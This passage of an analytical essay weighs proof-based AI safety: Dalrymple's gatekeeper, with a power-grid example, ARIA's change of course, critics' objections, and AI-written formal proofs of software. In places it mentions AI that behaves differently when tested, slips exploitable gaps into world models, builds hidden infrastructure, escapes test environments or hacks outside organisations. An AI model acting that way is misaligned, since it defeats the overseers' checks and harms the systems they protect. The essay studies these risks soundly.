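| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
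| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

Specifications are rated from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers are rated from 0 to 10, and the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9. A level 7 verifier searches for the worst case and estimates its risk by a method that would be exact only with unlimited computation. Level 8 adds a limit on the estimate's error after a practical amount of computation, and level 9 gives an upper bound on the risk, with some form of proof. "Guaranteed" therefore covers some methods without a proof, and a level 7 estimate could be wrong by an unknown amount.

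*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that tests alone cannot give the assurance that advanced AI needs. Dalrymple points out that users can call a model repeatedly from inside a larger program, which creates far more situations than an evaluation can cover. Red teams, the experts who deliberately try to provoke unsafe behaviour, cannot try everything either. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee of the form

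P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C in I,

where I is an infinite family of plausible conditions.

Such a guarantee would depend on the world model, which needs testing because no proof can show that it matches reality. The approach therefore moves much of the testing from the AI to the model. This is often an improvement. Engineers have tested the laws of electric circuits for two centuries, and circuits behave the same whether or not they are being tested, whereas a capable AI may recognise a test and behave differently. The advantage shrinks if an untrusted AI drafted the model, since that AI could leave out a mechanism it intended to exploit.

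### A gatekeeper for a power grid

Dalrymple proposed applying these ideas through a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system's plan or action through only if it comes with an adequate safety guarantee. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would then examine the proofs. He suggested balancing electricity grids as one early use.

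The following example is illustrative. An AI proposes a plan for running a grid over the next day, and the specification allows the plan to add at most 10⁻⁶ to the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. Experts disagree about how the grid behaves under stress, so they supply three world models. For each model w, the added risk is

Δ(w) = P(blackout | plan, w) − P(blackout | do nothing, w).

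The gatekeeper requires a proof that Δ(w) is at most 10⁻⁶ in every model. The verifier can prove these upper bounds:

| World model | Upper bound on added risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| C | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | No |

The gatekeeper refuses the plan because of model C. If the experts gave C a 10% chance of being right and split the rest equally between A and B, the average bound would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit. The worst-case rule ignores these weights, which protects against misplaced confidence but also lets one pessimistic model block a useful plan. Even if C is right, the plan may not be dangerous, because the true added risk may be well below the bound. A better proof might lower the bound.

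Now suppose that the AI revises the plan and the bound for C falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷, with the other two unchanged. The gatekeeper approves the plan. In the real grid, however, a safety setting missing from all three models makes several power stations disconnect together, and the plan raises the probability of a blackout by one percentage point, which is ten thousand times the limit. The theorem about A, B and C is still true, but none of them matches the real grid.

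If δ is the probability that the real grid lies outside the set, and nobody knows what the plan would do there, the best overall bound on the added risk is about 10⁻⁶ + δ. If δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, however good the proof is. To justify an overall figure near 10⁻⁶, the experts would have to be about 99.9999% sure that their set includes the real grid. This calculation is pessimistic, since a plan that is safe in three different models may well be safe in a fourth. But the proof does not cover the fourth model, so any argument that the plan is safe there would have to rest on engineering judgement or testing.

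*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that small errors in a model also build up over time. If a model has an independent chance ε of being wrong at each step, its chance of being right for all n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.1%, this is 98% after a day but only about 0.02% after a year. Limiting each deployment to a short period lets engineers update the model before they renew the guarantee. Dalrymple would also monitor incoming data for signs that the environment no longer matches the model, and switch to a more cautious backup policy when verification fails, much as in the Simplex design for cars.

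The specification also needs care. Even with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per plan, an AI that submitted a new plan every five minutes could add about 10% over a year's 105,000 plans. Comparing overall probabilities can also hide harm. Suppose a plan prevents a blackout in the north in 1% of cases and causes one in the south in a different 1%. The plan passes because the overall probability of a blackout stays the same. Dalrymple's example of a stricter specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The plan would fail this specification because of the people in the south.

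### The ARIA programme changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. It originally had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI for the gatekeeper, and applications. Dalrymple hoped success would persuade the main developers and governments to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the danger had passed. He thought such an agreement could become rational if the work took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

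ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand in November 2025, while it was still choosing a team, and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that advanced models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway. He thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

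ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. davidad became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She prioritises making society more resilient, with tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware. One of davidad's suggestions was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. A precedent is HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

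This change of course is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers are technically feasible. ARIA stopped funding the machine learning strand because it expected other developers to provide the skills, which is encouraging for the steps that depend on AI ability. But the cancellation also removed a planned test of the whole idea, in which Dalrymple had wanted to train a controller for a complex system, prove bounds on its risk, and show that it outperformed controllers without such proofs. An early application project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has done useful groundwork by interviewing more than 80 specialists, building mathematical models and starting work with industrial partners, but it has not yet tested a gatekeeper.

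The shift to cybersecurity also makes modelling easier. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the software, the machine it runs on and the messages that can arrive, but not of how a power grid responds to a heatwave. Success would show that AI can make large proofs practical, but it would leave open whether anyone can write a good enough model of the grid. Ammann lists the speed of expansion beyond cybersecurity as an open question. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

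The evidence about adoption is clearer, and less favourable to the original plan. According to ARIA, progress in AI has disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" ("dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes). Developers released powerful general-purpose models without waiting for gatekeepers, and they might have done so even if gatekeepers had already worked well. A grid operator could still install a gatekeeper without an international agreement. This would help protect the grid from the operator's own AI but not from an attacker's, so there is a good case for verifying the grid's software first.

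## The case against, and the evidence on the points in dispute

The main critics accept that proofs are valuable for software, but object to extending proof-based guarantees to bodies, machines and people. Andrew Dickson made this argument at length in 2024, in response to *Provably Safe Systems* and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Omohundro replied to him.

### Modelling the physical world

Dickson's central point is that a proof applies to a system of symbols. Engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk on Mars missions to software. Roughly half of those missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would lower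 the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also argues that if proofs that a drone cannot crash were practical, some should already exist, because they would be worth a great deal of money. Omohundro accepts their absence as some evidence, but he thinks that stronger adversaries and proofs that are easier to produce are about to change the situation. He cited forecasts that AI would reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026, which it did. This does not settle the disagreement, because Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs and expects the hard part to be modelling and specification.

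Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Omohundro replies that physics does have one for everyday purposes. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, covers ordinary events at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers also have their own models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists are now writing their models in Lean. Other readers objected that nobody can derive the freezing of water from the fundamental equations without experiments to guide the approximations. One of them agreed with Omohundro about the physics but still doubted that it would help formal verification.

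Even a good model needs data about the starting state. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of activity in a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A Google project mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

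Omohundro's answer is that simulation is only one way to prove things about a physical system. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and moving at speed v. Its energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

stays constant, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long one waits. One needs only an upper limit on E, not an exact measurement of the starting state. Friction lowers E, so the bound survives it, although a push from outside could break it. The constant energy is an invariant, like the rule about the airlock doors.

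Many systems have no known invariant that rules out the harm in question. If small errors in the starting data grow tenfold each day, each extra decimal place of measurement extends the forecast by only one day. Omohundro's reply is therefore most convincing for machines that engineers can design around an invariant. Whether a new virus is harmless depends on how the human immune system responds, and nobody designed that system around an invariant.

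Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes the same criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that requiring DNA synthesisers to prove their products safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A defender of the proposals replied that he was criticising too ambitious a version, since a synthesiser could be provably unable to make certain known pathogens. That guarantee would be useful, but it would not stop someone from making a new pathogen.

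A related objection concerns a program's effects on other software. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach.

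Omohundro would instead verify the servers and have infrastructure refuse any request that lacks a proof of compliance. This approach is consistent, but it works only where people have replaced older systems with verified ones. He expects the remaining older systems to be vulnerable during a transition that "may involve great hardship and loss of life". Another reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge and said he did not yet understand the dynamics well.

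### Verified software and general AI

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that proofs about model weights will help. He says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools, and that proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real model. The results on image classifiers and GPT-2 small are consistent with his doubts.

He objects that world models only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. The two methods are more alike than he suggests. A formal world model lets a computer search for combinations of events that nobody thought to list, but omitting a mechanism from the model is as serious a problem as omitting it from an informal list.

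He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for general AI. He expects hand-written or generated code to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks that restricting AI to tools is unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by putting it in a loop that asks it for the best next action and carries out each answer automatically.

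A gatekeeper avoids part of this objection because developers can still use a general AI, with the gatekeeper checking what it proposes. But if no one can find proofs for most useful plans, a company that removes its gatekeeper will get more done than a competitor that keeps one. How much a company gives up for safety therefore depends on how often people can find proofs for useful plans, and there is little evidence about this outside software.

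### Proofs for real software

Both critics welcome verified code, but until recently it was too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, which has only about 8,700 lines of C, took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a study with the formal verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of existing open-source libraries.

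The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random or altered inputs and checking for crashes. In each test, a small piece of code called an entry point passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a formal property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's checker examined them.

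EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible share of them.

OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. It lists about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. People need to review the property being proved and the model of the machine, but not the proofs.

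The search for proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that caused it to write past the end of a block of memory when given certain inputs. These discoveries are good evidence that proof adds something to testing in practice.

Anthropic is also releasing specifications for programs it could not verify, so 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate. Some programs needed code changes before they could be verified, and for those the theorem covers the repaired program, not the version people had already installed.

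"No crash" is also a much weaker property than the full specification that seL4 meets. The same project went further in one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression method, conforms to the format's published standard. That is closer to full correctness, though a compression format has an unusually clear standard.

A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the family of processors in many ordinary computers. Two security groups, Zellic and V12, produced the proof with advanced AI models and expert guidance. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, the simpler processor design in Anthropic's study. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so the user does not have to trust the compiler.

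These results strongly favour the proponents on the narrow question of whether real software can be formally verified. Sceptics who still doubt it should change their minds if AI can verify a web browser or an operating system with many processes running at once, and can update the proofs each time developers change the code. Proponents should become less confident if the proofs fall behind those changes, or if attackers break into verified programs about as often as they did before verification.

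### Whether the theorem is the right one

The guarantee in Anthropic's study holds only for a single-threaded program, compiled for RISC-V, running with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux. It therefore does not cover bugs that appear only when two parts of a program run at the same time. A compiler may also produce different behaviour for another processor, so the theorem does not automatically apply to a copy of the library on an x86 laptop.

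The property itself leaves out even more. A program that accepts every password and exits normally never crashes, so it would pass. Taking the specifications from existing fuzz tests has an advantage, though, because people had already decided what those tests should check. Claude did not have to invent the goal and could not make it easier without changing the test.

A bug can also be in software that the verified code needs to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory overflow in the Lean runtime. The proof about zlib could still be correct, because it did not cover the code containing the overflow.

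In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They agree that the method is already good at finding bugs. An Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal version of one of the company's programs, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. But a proof about Claude's version does not prove the same thing about the original program.

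In one benchmark, Claude had to write a formal specification of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper about the underlying method. The result passed every check but bore little relation to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

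A specification can also make a false statement provable. Another benchmark included the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51; the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One AI system translated the statement into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, any conclusion follows from it, and the checker would correctly accept a proof that the answer is 51. This kind of error was worst in the specialised systems that were best at translating correct statements, so a more capable translator is not necessarily more faithful.

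The same gap appears in more advanced mathematics. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean, and 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Using a second AI as the reviewer only partly helps, since AI judges in another study missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

Software companies have run into similar problems. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that it was harder to write the definitions and statements that people have to trust than to write the proofs. The work was still worthwhile because it revealed that one of the company's protocols had a slightly weaker privacy property than its paper claimed. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes verifying parts of a blockchain. A proof about the design could miss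 errors where the code departed from the design, but a proof about the code itself found a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

Engineers can partly close the gap between the model and the real program. They can generate the model from the code with a translator that follows fixed rules, and verify that translator once. They can also run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, although this is testing rather than proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is more optimistic, because the proof checker rejects any bad proof and writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. That argument is persuasive for a sorting program but less so for a power grid.

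Present evidence favours the critics, at least when AI writes both the specification and the model and nobody reviews them. A blind trial could change this assessment if independent experts searched for harmful behaviour that an approved specification permits and rarely found any. For physical systems, the world model should also predict real failures before they happen. If faithfulness stays near 60% while proof success approaches 100%, better provers will mostly produce more theorems of uncertain relevance.

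### Where proof could make AI safer

A verified library makes software harder for anyone to attack, but it contributes to AI safety only if it reduces the harm that AI systems do. It could stop an agent from escaping its test environment, protect a model's weights from theft, or keep an AI out of a water company's network. It would do much less against an AI that persuades an employee to grant it access or misuses access it already has.

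Researchers have been moving towards these narrower uses. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is the largest example. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) explains that a newsletter that used to cover progress in guaranteed safe AI changed its name partly because "guarantee" does not suggest the "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a RAND study in June 2026 examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

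Galois, a verification company, makes the optimistic case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. If AI can automate proofs, defenders may be able to prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to fix each one after someone finds it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious and predicts that better AI will remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers.

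The weakness of current testing strengthens the case for trying formal verification. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during tests, and argues that the ability to check AI is falling behind what AI can do. Taylor runs an AI company, but he also set up the US government's centre for AI standards. He proposes public, standardised tests that include formal checks. Combining the two methods seems sensible, since the weakness of testing does not make it any easier to write a specification for harm.

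Hatfield-Dodds's position fits this evidence well. He supports formal verification as one approach among several, but objects to claims that it can replace work on how AI systems themselves behave. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that it is "the only path" needs stronger evidence, because proof would have to cover the routes by which an AI could do serious harm, not just the software along some of them.

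Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving the same capable AI agents the same tasks in an ordinary environment and in a verified one, then recording every escape and how it happened. Investigators could also sort real incidents by cause. If most exploit programming errors, verified software would prevent a large share of the harm, and critics should give it more weight. If most involve stolen passwords, permitted requests or people who were fooled, better proofs about code would leave most of the problem unsolved.
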